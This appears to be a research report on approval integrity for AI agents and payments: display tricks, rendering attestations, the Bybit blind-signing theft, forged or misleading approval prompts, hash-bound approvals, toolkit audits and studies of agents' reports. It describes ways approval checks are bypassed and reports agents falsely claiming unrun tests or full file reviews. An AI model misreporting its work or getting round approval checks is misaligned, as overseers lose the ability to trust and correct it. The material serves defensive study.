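Some characters are instructions to a display. The backspace character, for example, can remove text from view while leaving it in the file (*What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, 2024). Terminals, the text windows in which programmers run commands, also respond to longer sequences that move the cursor, change colors or erase a line. The Unicode Consortium leaves the meaning of these sequences to other standards, so their effect depends on the program that displays the text.

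Two engineers can open the same log, both find its signature valid, and still see different text. One prints the file to a terminal, which executes the control codes in it, and a line disappears. The other uses a viewer that shows the codes as visible symbols and sees every line.

Line breaks in logged text can create false entries that look real. In a plain-text log with one event per line, a supplier's name might include a line break followed by text formatted like an approval. The log then appears to show an approval that never happened. Security specialists call this log injection. Agents are particularly exposed to it because they copy text from invoices, emails and web pages into their tool calls, and the harness copies the tool calls into the log. An attacker can therefore add false entries to the log without access to it. If the harness signs the log afterwards, the signature covers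 the false line too.

JSON prevents the basic version of this by storing an ordinary line break inside a string as a backslash and the letter "n", so the entry remains a single one. The problem returns if a log viewer turns those two characters back into a line break without indenting or marking the text that follows.

Some programs treat certain characters as line breaks and others do not. Leroy and Davis give the example of U+2028, the "line separator", placed between a comment and a safety check. A reviewer's editor shows the check on its own line, but the compiler does not recognize U+2028 as a line break, so it treats the check as part of the comment and ignores it. Canonicalization does not remove this character, so a signed record can appear as one line in one viewer and two in another.

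Bray and Hoffman see two reasonable ways to handle problematic characters: rejecting the text or replacing each such character with a visible placeholder. They warn that silently deleting malformed text is a known security risk. Deletion would also leave the reader unaware that anything was wrong.

### Markdown and small windows

Agents often write in Markdown, a notation in which, for example, asterisks around a word make it bold. When an interface renders Markdown, the displayed text differs from what the agent wrote. The interface can show a link's label without its address, and many interfaces hide HTML comments.

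Ordinary business text can also trigger the notation by accident. Suppose an agent lists two invoices for approval:

```
1047. Norwood Tools
1052. Avery Paper
```

Under the common Markdown rules, this is a numbered list. Software counts up from the first number, so the screen shows Avery Paper as 1048. The manager sees the wrong invoice number even though neither the agent nor the interface has malfunctioned. An approval screen can avoid this by showing values from a tool call as plain text and using Markdown only for the agent's comments.

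Size limits can also cut off a long value or push the last lines out of view. Cryptocurrency wallets often shorten an account address to its first and last few characters, and thieves generate addresses that match a familiar one in those characters. Software can require a person to scroll to the end before the "Approve" button works, but people can scroll without reading. It seems better to keep the amount and payee in a fixed place above any long text, and to refuse the request if either does not fit.

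### Rendering that a checker can repeat

*Binding Deterministic Rendering and Display Attestations to Human-Authorization Receipts* (Schrock, 2026) starts from the same mismatch as in the Norwood payment and proposes a two-part method for making the displayed text checkable.

The first is a renderer that works as a pure function, which means that its output depends only on its input. The renderer takes the canonical action and produces text. It may not consult the clock, the user's language settings, a random number or any outside file. It reads a fixed list of fields in a fixed order and gives each one a fixed label. For invoice 1047, the result might be:

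```
Action: payment
Target: Norwood Tools
Amount: 82000
Currency: USD
```

Any program that follows the rules produces these lines, byte for byte, from the same action. The renderer also computes a hash of the rendering.

The renderer must neutralize unsafe values in a specified way before displaying them, for instance by replacing an invisible character with a visible code, or refuse to render the action. Schrock lists direction-changing characters, control characters, look-alike letters and excessive length as unsafe. Schrock considers refusal safe, whereas guessing at an unfamiliar field or silently cutting off text makes a detectable failure undetectable.

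The second part is a display attestation, in which the program on the manager's device signs a statement that it displayed this rendering of this action. The statement contains both hashes and is stored beside the approval receipt, so older software can still check the receipt. A company can require a valid attestation before high-stakes actions go ahead.

To check the payment, a verifier takes the signed action, runs the renderer again and compares the result with the rendering that the manager's device submitted. Three cases show what this can detect:

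| Manager's screen | Rendering the device submits | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| $82,000 | $82,000 | Match |
| $1.00 | $1.00 | Mismatch, rejected |
| $1.00 | $82,000 | Match |

The second case covers most honest mistakes. If the screen's code reads the quantity instead of the price, or displays a sentence that the agent wrote, the text will not match the renderer's output. The company can stop the payment if it checks for this first, but an auditor who checks a month later can only establish that something went wrong.

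In the third case, a limit that Schrock admits, a dishonest or compromised device can attest to the correct text but show the manager something else. The draft states that this attack "can remain cheap and scalable" and forbids programmers from presenting the scheme as a solution to WYSIWYS. A verifier must report the approval signature and the display evidence as separate results, because neither implies the other.

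There are also smaller gaps. The renderer fixes the text but not the font or window size, so a correct line can still end up out of view. Because the output is identical in every country, it cannot adapt to its reader. If the renderer wrote "82,000", a German manager might read it as eighty-two, since German uses the comma as a decimal mark. Look-alike letters are hard to neutralize without making genuine Ukrainian or Greek names unreadable. Schrock's description of the test suite mentions direction-changing characters, control characters and excessive length, but not look-alikes.

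The proposal has no official standing. It is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF, and the IETF has not adopted it. Its author works for a company called EMILIA Protocol, which has published working code. The current version is dated September 11, 2026 and expires in March 2027 unless someone renews it.

### Displays that other software cannot change

Closing the remaining gap requires a screen that malicious software cannot control. Smart cards have long had this problem, since they protect a private key but have no display. Stabell-Kulø, Arild and Myrvang (1999), in *Providing authentication to messages signed with a smart card in hostile environments*, considered a card attached to a computer that its owner cannot trust. Their solution needed a separate server to verify messages, a secret table and a one-time code.

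Banks took a simpler approach and gave customers a card reader with a small screen and keypad. In *Designed to Fail*, Blom, de Koning Gans and colleagues (2012) studied one such reader from a large Dutch bank. They considered the general design a potentially very strong defense, because the customer can check the payment on the reader even if an attacker controls the browser. But a serious flaw in this reader let malicious software on the computer get the card to sign payments the customer had not approved, so the screen offered little protection.

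On supported devices with Android 9 or later, Android Protected Confirmation lets an app have the phone display a short message through a protected part of the system. Ordinary apps, and even a compromised operating system, should not be able to alter the displayed message. If the person confirms, the phone signs the message.

An app can also attach extra data, which the phone signs but does not display. In the invoice case, a badly designed app could put "Pay Norwood Tools $1.00" in the message and 82000 in the extra data. The phone would show only the message but sign both. Schrock therefore requires the company's server to check the exact message as well as the phone's evidence that a protected confirmation took place. A deterministic renderer could supply that message.

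European law has a similar rule for payments. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which has applied since September 2019, a bank that must use strong authentication for a remote electronic payment has to tell the payer the amount and the payee. The confirmation code must be specific to both, and changing either one invalidates the code. This is called dynamic linking. The bank also has to protect the information it displays to the payer.

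If the rule applied to invoice 1047, a code that the manager generated for $1.00 would not work for $82,000. However, regulators can exempt payment systems that only businesses use, if satisfied that those systems are secure enough. And for a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the list of payees, so two suppliers' amounts could be swapped without changing either.

### The Bybit theft

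Protected hardware helps only if it can display what it is signing, but it often receives just a hash. *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture*, a university thesis, calls this "blind signing". Estonians have made hundreds of millions of electronic signatures with their ID cards. When they sign through a browser, the website supplies a hash, and they cannot verify which document it came from.

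The same weakness contributed to the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, which did not involve an AI agent. On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

Bybit kept the money in an account that required several employees to approve each transfer. Employees prepared transfers on a website run by another company, Safe, and signed them with hardware wallets, small devices that hold a private key and have their own screen. The thieves broke into the computer of a Safe developer and changed the website's code. When Bybit's employees opened what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own accounts, the page displayed the expected details but sent different data to their devices. The transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the account.

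Every signature was genuine. Requiring several people to sign did not help, because they all relied on the same altered page. The hardware wallets could have provided an independent view, but for this type of transaction they showed little more than hashes, which a person cannot interpret without a separate tool. Minutes after the theft, the thieves restored the website's original code. Investigators found the altered version in files saved by the employees' browsers.

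The theft drew attention to "clear signing", which means showing the details of a transaction in readable form on the device that signs it. In 2024, the wallet maker Ledger had proposed a common format for this, ERC-7730. Under this format, the developer of a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, writes a file explaining what each field in a transaction means and how to display it. The wallet can then show "Send 500 USDC to" and an address instead of a string of code. In June 2025, the Ethereum Foundation listed blind signing among the main security problems for the network's users.

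Clear signing depends on those files being correct, so somebody has to review them. If a contract has no file, a wallet has nothing readable to show for it. The Bybit case also shows that a readable function name is not enough. The thieves named the crucial function in their contract "transfer", so a wallet that displayed only the name would have reassured the signers. ERC-7730 ties each description to a particular contract at a particular address, so the thieves could not have reused a genuine contract's description for their own.

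## Approval prompts and the actions they authorize

A hardware wallet only has to display transactions, but a coding agent, which writes and runs software on a programmer's computer, may ask to run almost any command. The person approving a command often relies on the agent to explain what the command does.

### How a coding agent asks for permission

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model requests a command and the harness checks it against a set of rules. A rule can block the command, let it run or require approval. Anthropic's documentation shows a typical prompt from Manual mode, in which a person decides. The prompt contains the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test` and four options: approve, approve and stop asking about commands of this kind, switch to auto mode, or refuse.

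In an approval prompt, the command is the text the harness will run. The description is the agent's own account of the command and has no effect on what runs. A prompt with a wrong description looks as orderly as one with a correct description. A programmer can ignore the description and read `npm test`, but that command runs whatever script the project has defined as its test. With a forty-line command, the description may be all that a busy person reads. A description that plainly doesn't fit the command is still a good reason to refuse.

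In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) tested Claude Code without any attacker. In 2 of 20 runs, the description left out the name of the file the command touched. Wang checked only for the file's name, so the test cannot show whether the omission would mislead a reader or whether the other 18 descriptions were adequate.

Software, rather than a person, often reviews approval requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code starts in auto mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and in that mode a classifier makes most approval decisions. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex, the company's coding agent, combines limits enforced by the operating system with a policy on when to stop and ask. In the Auto-review setting, a separate agent judges requests to go beyond those limits.

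### Reported flaws and vendors' responses

In September 2025, the security company Checkmarx showed that an agent's approval prompt can misdescribe the action it authorizes (Security Boulevard, *Checkmarx Surfaces Lies-in-the-Middle Attack to Compromise AI Tools*, 2025). Checkmarx's *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging* records the vendors' replies. Anthropic acknowledged two reports about Claude Code and classed both as "Informative", outside its threat model (the dangers a product's designers aim to prevent). Microsoft closed a related report about Copilot Chat in November 2025 without a fix. It said the behavior required several non-default user steps and did not reproduce reliably, but it passed the finding to its engineers as a way to make the product more transparent.

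In July 2026, Wiz's *GhostApproval* reported a flaw in six coding agents. Some agents' approval prompts did not show a file's real destination. The others changed the file before the person could decide, or without asking for approval.

| Product | What the person saw | Status at publication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A prompt without the real destination | Rejected as outside the threat model; current versions show a warning |
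| Cursor | A prompt without the real destination | Fixed |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt without the real destination | Fixed |
| Amazon Q Developer | An "Undo" button after the change | Fixed |
| Windsurf | "Accept" and "Reject" buttons after the change | Acknowledged, no further update |
| Augment | No prompt | Acknowledged, no further update |

Anthropic argued that the user had confirmed trust in the folder at the start of the session and had then approved the edit. Wiz replies that informed consent requires accurate information, which seems right. Trusting a folder is a reason to expect no malicious files in it, but the prompt should also let the user catch the agent's own mistakes, and the user cannot do that without knowing which file will change.

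The two companies' accounts also differ on dates. The day before publication, Anthropic told Wiz that it had added a warning in version 2.1.32 on February 5, nine days before receiving the report. Wiz's table of findings lists version 2.1.42, and the article does not explain the difference.

### Consent Integrity

None of these vendors had an agreed standard for what an approval prompt must guarantee. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, proposes one, called Consent Integrity, by adapting "What You See Is What You Sign" to agents. It relies on a mediator, a trusted program that sits between the agent and the computer. Let A be a consequential action and R(A) the description that the person sees. The definition has four conditions:

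1. Truthful rendering. The mediator computes R(A) from A itself, not from anything the agent wrote about A.
2. Faithfulness. R(A) includes the facts about A that matter for security, even if an encoding hides them.
3. Trusted path. R(A) reaches the person, and the answer returns, through a channel that the agent cannot draw on, cover or answer by itself.
4. Binding to execution. No other action A′ runs under the approval given for R(A).

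The facts in the second condition are a fixed list: sending data over a network and where the data goes, running downloaded code, reading passwords or keys, irreversible destruction, gaining higher privileges, and writing outside the project's folder.

The conditions can fail separately. In the case of invoice 1047, the first condition fails if the agent writes "Pay Norwood Tools $1.00" and the screen repeats it. If software builds the screen from the tool call but omits the amount, the first condition is met, but the second fails if the list of facts covers amounts. If the agent can press "Approve" itself, the third fails, no matter how good the description is. If the manager approves $82,000 and the payment software sends $92,000, only the fourth fails.

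Weng gives two reasons why agent actions are harder to present for approval than bank transfers. First, the component that usually writes the summary is the one under suspicion, so a different component has to produce what the person sees. Second, the mediator has to start from a low-level event, such as a program launch or a file write, and work out what it means to a person. For some events, no decoder can do this fully. A compiled program, for example, is a long series of machine instructions, and no tool can reliably list everything that an arbitrary one will do.

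The second condition, faithfulness, is therefore an ideal, so Weng adds a version relative to a given analyzer, D, and leaves the other three conditions unchanged. In this version, the mediator must show every security-relevant fact that D can soundly extract, and must mark as uninspectable or high-risk any action that D cannot classify. The aim is to prevent "silent approval bypasses", in which a security-relevant action runs after approval although the person saw neither the relevant fact nor a warning.

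Without the mark, a check that found nothing and a check that could not be completed would produce the same clean prompt, so an attacker could get a clean prompt by making a command harder to decode. With the mark, hiding the command's meaning produces a warning instead.

However, the weaker definition sets no minimum quality for D. An analyzer that decoded nothing and marked every action uninspectable would satisfy it but help nobody. The definition is useful only alongside a count of how often actions are marked uninspectable.

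### Inside the mediator

Weng wrote a prototype in about 500 lines of Python. It handles decoding, rendering and hash comparison, and Weng assumes the other steps work.

| Step | What happens | Built or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | The mediator catches every consequential action before it runs | Assumed |
| Decode | It strips padding, undoes encodings, reads any script the command would start and extracts the security-relevant facts | Built |
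| Render | It writes a description from those facts | Built |
| Ask | The person sees the description and answers through a protected channel | Assumed |
| Compare | The mediator hashes the action about to run and compares the result with the approved hash | Built |
| Execute | The action runs, and the agent has no other way to run it | Assumed |

An action runs without a prompt unless the mediator finds a dangerous fact about it or cannot inspect it. To avoid needless prompts, the mediator also records where files came from during a session. It checks a script when the agent writes it and reuses the verdict when the script runs. If a file came from the internet, the mediator treats running it as running downloaded code.

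In one example, the agent describes a command as "Apply the recommended editor settings", but the command contains an encoded instruction to download and run a program. The mediator decodes the instruction and shows a warning that the command executes code from the network, along with the code's source address.

The steps the prototype assumes matter at least as much as the ones it implements. If the agent can reach the command line by another route, the action bypasses the mediator. Weng suggests closing such routes with the operating system's sandboxing features, but the prototype does not do this. The tests used a stand-in program instead of a commercial agent, and it gave a harmless description while attempting something else. The analysis took an average of 0.056 milliseconds, excluding the assumed steps.

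### Results on abusive and ordinary commands

Weng needed test commands from an outside source, so he or she used 1,330 from GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. The commands covered 478 programs. The prototype passed 10.0% silently and flagged the other 90.0%, 405 with a specific warning and 792 as uninspectable.

In 85 of the 133 silent passes, the command wrote to a temporary folder. The prototype does not count that as outside the project, although writing there can be one step of an attack. Another 19 wrote files inside the project that could do harm only if a later step used them, and 8 were basic operations such as creating a folder. The remaining 21 were clear misses, less than 2% of the overall total.

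On tldr-pages, a community collection of everyday examples for command-line tools, the prototype asked for approval on 95.9% of the 28,798 commands and marked 87.0% of them uninspectable. Some of the prompts were reasonable, because some ordinary commands delete data or need special privileges. But the prototype marked 83.4% of all the commands uninspectable only because the tool was not on its list of trusted tools.

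A person would learn little from the mark, because the prototype gave it to about 60% of the abusive commands and 87% of the ordinary ones. A programmer would probably see the mark less often in practice, because the collection covers 6,503 tools and most people use only a few common ones.

The prototype did much better on a small test set that Weng wrote alongside it. Of 22 malicious cases, it fully explained 17, flagged 5 and passed none silently, and it raised no false alarms on 10 harmless workflows. Weng warns against relying on these numbers because the same person designed the test and the analyzer. An earlier version of the prototype had also passed nothing silently on its own test set, but it missed common abuses of trusted tools.

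The GTFOBins figure needs a similar but smaller caveat. The catalogue is independent, but the prototype first passed 15.0% of those commands. Weng then reduced this to 10.0% by making it detect more kinds of file access.

### The list of trusted tools

All 133 silent passes went through a tool on the trusted list. The list exists because prompts for every command would make the mediator unbearable to use. But an ordinary tool can do harm with the right arguments, so each addition to the list removes some prompts and gives an attacker another tool to misuse. With an empty list, silent passes would approach zero, and nearly every ordinary command would be marked uninspectable.

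Weng considers this the main finding and argues that a mediator that only examines commands from outside cannot avoid the trade-off. Better analysis can help, as the drop from 15.0% to 10.0% suggests, but without a tldr figure from before the change, we can't tell how many extra prompts it added. Weng proposes monitoring the requests a program makes to the operating system as it runs, but leaves this for future work.

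Commercial agents face the same choice. Claude Code has a built-in set of commands, including `ls`, `cat` and `grep`, that it treats as read-only and runs without asking. Users cannot edit the set, but they can add rules that require a prompt for a particular command. In Manual mode, Claude Code also asks when it cannot fully parse a command, and it always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters. This is essentially the uninspectable rule, although Claude Code does not have to tell the user that the analysis failed.

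A person who chooses the option to stop being asked about `npm test` approves every later command that begins with those words. The harness saves this rule for future sessions in the same project. A hash cannot tie that approval to an exact action, because the agent has not yet written the later commands.

### A payment that changes after approval

For a single action, the comparison is simple. Suppose the finance manager's repaired screen correctly shows a payment of $82,000 to Norwood Tools. The manager approves it at 14:02, and the mediator stores the hash of this canonical form:

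```
{"amount":82000,"invoice":1047,"payee":"Norwood Tools"}
```

At 14:03, the payment is about to run, but the call has changed:

```
{"amount":92000,"invoice":1047,"payee":"Norwood Tools"}
```

The mediator hashes the new version. One digit differs, so the hashes do not match, and the mediator blocks the payment. The manager then has to see and approve a new request, whether an attacker altered the amount or the agent added a genuine late fee.

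Weng's prototype blocked all three swaps in its test. Weng calls the result a demonstration that the code works, not an empirical finding, because different actions produce different hashes by design.

The comparison protects only what the record contains. The record for invoice 1047 has no bank account number. If the payment software looks up Norwood's account by name, and someone changes the supplier file between 14:02 and 14:03, the hash will match and the money will go to the wrong account. The company could add the account number to the record, or check the surrounding facts again just before payment. *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, teaches the second approach. The program confirms that details such as the list of recipients are unchanged. If they have changed, it stops and prepares a new request. In the slides' example, an approval also expires after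 15 minutes and works only once.

### Tests on released products

In *Loopjacking*, Kumar (2026) tested a similar case on released software for building agents. One user could request a transfer but not approve it. An administrator approved a transfer of 20 units to a known vendor, and the user then changed the pending request to 2,000 units to a different destination. All the transfers were simulated.

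Seven tested versions of Agno AgentOS executed the changed transfer. They checked that the administrator had approved something in that run, but did not compare the new arguments with the approved ones. Twelve versions of LangGraph Agent Server did the same, but only if the company's settings let someone other than the approver edit the pending request. The OpenAI Agents SDK recorded the exact approved call and rejected the changed one in all six trials.

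Kumar also tested OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands on other machines. It showed the approver only part of a command and then ran all of it. The next version rejected the mismatch. A hash of the complete command would not have helped the approver, because the fault was in the display and the command did not change after approval.

A broader audit followed in October 2026. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, examined ten toolkits and could measure binding in eight:

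| Result | Toolkits |
|---|---|
| Passed | OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen, the Model Context Protocol's Python SDK |
| Partly passed | Google ADK |
| Failed | LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI, CrewAI |

Google's toolkit rejected changed calls that arrived through its normal interface but did not reject changes made by someone who could write to its stored sessions. Agno still ran changed calls in version 3.1.3, the latest that Kodathala and colleagues tested. These results describe the toolkits' built-in approval features, and a careful developer can add the missing checks.

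The Model Context Protocol's toolkit passed the binding test. It keeps the call's arguments on the server, where the approver's software cannot alter them. But the server also writes the question the user sees, which can omit details of the call. In a separate test, Kodathala and colleagues set up two payments, 10 to one account and 10,000 to another, that produced byte-for-byte identical prompts. Both payments ran after the user's software accepted the prompts.

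The audit left out Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Wang did test Claude Code, but with permissions set in advance instead of live prompts. In 18 of 19 runs, a second agent started by the main agent used a permission that the main agent held. When Wang replayed the runs, a check that also records which agent holds the permission stopped this.

Another of Wang's tests shows a limit of any check on the command's text. The permission covered one exact command, which saves a programmer's changes to the project's history. In 9 of 20 runs, the command also saved a change to a file not named in the command, because the project's settings added the file automatically. In eight of those nine runs, the command matched the approved text exactly, so a hash comparison would have allowed it. Wang's check stopped only the ninth, in which the agent had attached a second command.

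Wang built these traps into the projects, so the rates don't measure how often such things happen in ordinary work, but they do show that binding depends on good decoding. An account number and an amount nearly determine what a payment call does, whereas a shell command may start programs that don't appear in its text.

### A gateway that holds the credentials

Kodathala and colleagues also built a system, called ASU, that fills in parts of the process that Weng assumed. A gateway on a separate computer controls access to email, payments and other services, and the agent must send its calls through it. For a consequential call, the gateway stores the call, builds a card from it and shows the card on the user's phone. If the user agrees, the phone signs the hash and the gateway runs the stored call. If the agent sends different arguments in the meantime, the gateway refuses them. ASU does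 not protect against actions that bypass the gateway.

ASU avoids much of the decoding problem by requiring each tool to declare its arguments and their types. The gateway rejects any call with an undeclared argument and always prompts for approval of calls to tools that have no declaration.

The phone signs with an ordinary passkey, a website login key that cannot sign arbitrary records. The server chooses the challenge that a passkey signs at login, so ASU works around this limit by deriving the challenge from the action's hash.

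The test of the card used 15 language models as approvers, which is realistic for products that already let a model decide. Each model saw 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they had only the agent's description, and 98% with the card. In one case, the agent was supposed to email a report to the user's boss and added a hidden recipient. All 15 models approved the request when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw the card, which listed both addresses.

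The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the card, and none when they saw the description. Most of those refusals came from a flaw in the test. The emails contained placeholder text instead of a real report, and the card showed it. Without the refusals that mentioned the placeholder, the rate would have been 2%.

Kodathala and colleagues used simple programs to simulate approvers rather than testing people, so their results show what follows from a given habit but not how common it is. A simulated approver that compared the card with the task let 3% of attacks through, compared with 54% when it saw only the agent's description. Those 3% were all actions that the gateway's policy allowed without a prompt, so a trusted list was again the weak point. A simulated approver that believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen let 54% through even with the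 card, because the card included that explanation in a box marked untrusted. Removing the box cut the figure to 5%. The box made almost no difference for the language models.

The separate phone brought no measurable benefit over a trusted card on the agent's own computer. However, the experiments never tampered with that computer's display, and protection against such tampering is the main reason to use a second device. The phone is also vulnerable to a false display, because a passkey signs the challenge without displaying it and the user depends on the gateway's web page to show the right card. Kodathala and colleagues assume in their security proof that the page is honest. When they removed that assumption, their proof software found an attack in which the page shows one action and the phone signs another.

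## How far agents' reports match their work

An agent writes its report after its actions have run. In the invoice case, the agent wrote "I paid invoice 1047 as approved," and the person who set the task may read nothing else.

A report can differ from the work in three ways. The agent may leave out an action, such as a change it made to Norwood's bank account number in the supplier file. It may claim work it did not do, such as checking the invoice against a purchase order that it never opened. Or it may claim a result that the log does not establish, such as writing that Norwood has received the money when the log shows only that the bank accepted the request. That last claim may be true, but the agent has no evidence for it.

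Leaving out details is ordinary brevity if they would not change what the reader does next. A manager does not need to know that the agent opened the invoice twice, but does need to know about the new account number, because that would probably prompt a call to Norwood. An omission can also make a true sentence misleading. "I reviewed this month's invoices" suggests all of them, even if the agent opened only nine of the forty.

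Researchers measure these failures by comparing reports with logs. They generally take the log as correct, although a log can be incomplete too.

### How much of the log a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions that developers recorded while working on their own projects. Most of the sessions used Claude Code. They define omission as the share of logged actions that the report does not refer to:

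Omission = 1 − (logged actions that any claim refers to) / (all logged actions)

A language model split each report into claims. If a claim named a file or command, a program matched it to the first log entry containing that name. A model then looked for log entries that matched the remaining claims.

Across the 5,115 sessions with both a log and a usable report, reports referred to an average of about 9% of what the agent did (mean omission 0.906).

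The high omission rate mostly reflects how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, and the method matches each claim to at most one action. With four claims for 59 actions, omission cannot fall below 1 − 4/59, or about 0.93. The median was 0.949, equivalent to a report that covers three of 59 actions. The mean is lower because some sessions had short logs, which are easier to cover. The method also undercounts coverage when one claim describes several actions, since "I updated all twelve files" counts as a reference to one action.

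The score also treats all actions as equally important. Only 0.3% of the logged actions matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. An agent could leave all of these out of its reports and the average would barely change. A more useful measure for oversight would be how often agents leave out these commands.

Omissions in an agent's report are also only a weak sign that the developer will later change or remove its code. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where that happened.

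Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured recoverability, or how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report alone. They gave a model the report and asked it to list the actions the text implied, using six types such as reading, writing and running commands. They scored each list with F1, which combines precision (how much of the list is right) and recall (how much of the log the list covers). The mean F1 was 0.202 and the median was 0.143.

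They describe the mean F1 score as about a fifth of the log, but an F1 score is not a share of the log. If every listed action were correct, a score of 0.2 would mean that the list covered a ninth of the log. The length of the list also limits the score. A model that listed only four actions from a log of 59, all correctly, would score 0.13.

### Drift toward the plan

Agents often announce a plan before they start, and their reports may match the plan more closely than the work. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It does only the first two, but its report implies that it did all three. All three reported steps appear in the plan, but only two appear in the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich define a repair index as the share of reported steps that appear in the plan minus the share that appear in the log, which here is 3/3 − 2/3, or 1/3. A positive index means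 that the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

They could calculate the index for 2,327 sessions. The collection contains little of the models' reasoning, apparently only in summary, so they took the plans mostly from the agents' messages. The median index was zero, and 38.7% of sessions had a positive index, so reports did not generally favor the plan. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Reports were typically closer to the log when agents followed their plans exactly, and closer to the plan when agents departed furthest from it.

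Part of this correlation may come from how the measures work. A log with no test run raises both the measured departure from the plan and the index of any report that mentions testing. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the plan, log and report, and the result hardly changed, but these controls would not entirely remove the overlap. The index also compares only types of action, so it cannot show that a particular statement is false.

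The hand-checked examples are more direct evidence. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass," but it had only searched the test files and never ran them. In another, it reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge code changes into a project), but the log contained no command that would create one.

### OverclaimBench

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested more systematically whether agents claim work they did not do. In their test suite, OverclaimBench, an agent receives a set of files to review and must write a one-page brief that explains how it scoped the review. The five tasks are a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of computing infrastructure (100), a decision on whether to release a payments service (221), a check of mathematical proofs (240) and a work plan drawn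 from a software team's backlog (519).

All the files for a task fit in the context window of every commercial model tested, so those models did not skip files for lack of space. Each task contains one to four planted defects. In the infrastructure review, for example, someone has switched off the automatic response to a fraud alarm.

The test for whether an agent has "touched" a file is lenient. The agent passes if a tool's output showed it a single line that appears in no other file. Seeing the file's name in a list does not count. A program checks this from the transcript. If the agent missed any file, a model reads the agent's report and decides whether it falsely claims a full review, fails to mention the gap or admits it. Smyth and colleagues call the first two misleading.

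The researchers ran each of 12 models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. Agents missed at least one file in 774 of them (67.9%), and they gave a misleading report in 80.4% of those incomplete runs, or about 55% of all runs.

| Model | Runs | All files touched | Gap admitted | Gap not mentioned | Full review falsely claimed | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
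|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
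| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 100 | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100 | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |

The models misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 rarely claimed a full review that it had not done, but it usually failed to mention that its review was incomplete. Claude Opus 5 disclosed incomplete reviews more often than any other model, but every time it failed to disclose one, it made an explicit false claim.

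Some of the false claims were extreme. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 reported reading all 240 proofs in full but had touched only one. Other reports were subtler. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had not opened 85 of them. Claude Opus 5 showed in another run that an honest report was possible. It wrote that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named its largest group of unread proofs as the main gap.

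In 17.8% of the OverclaimBench runs where agents touched every file, they read less than half of the lines. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol touched all 240 proofs and reported reading them all, but it had seen only 57% of their lines. The benchmark's lenient test does not count this report as a false claim.

The rates apply to demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues found that simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior, so they made the tasks larger and spread the evidence across files. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made the results look worse for Anthropic's models.

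### Delegation and missed defects

Some agents can start subagents, separate agents that each handle part of a task. To test whether this helps, Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the rest.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
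| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

They conclude that delegation improves coverage but not honesty, because a larger share of the incomplete reviews was misleading. The increase came from the Claude models, since the share for the GPT models was already above 90%. But far fewer reviews were incomplete with subagents. The per-model figures add up to 276 misleading reports without subagents and 183 with them, so a user's chance of getting one fell from 46% to about 31%. The reviews that stayed incomplete may also have been unusual.

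When an agent delegates work, its subagents' reports can also be wrong. The main agent often has only those reports to go on, and Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them."

In the main experiment, agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it and 1.8% of the time when they had not, so unread files explain most of the misses. The false claim did not cause the difference, but it removes the user's reason to look again.

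Agents that admitted a gap missed an even larger share of the defects, 76.8%. Many of these runs were on the proof task, where the defects were harder to spot. An honest report is therefore not a sign of a better review, but the user learns from it that someone still has to read the rest.

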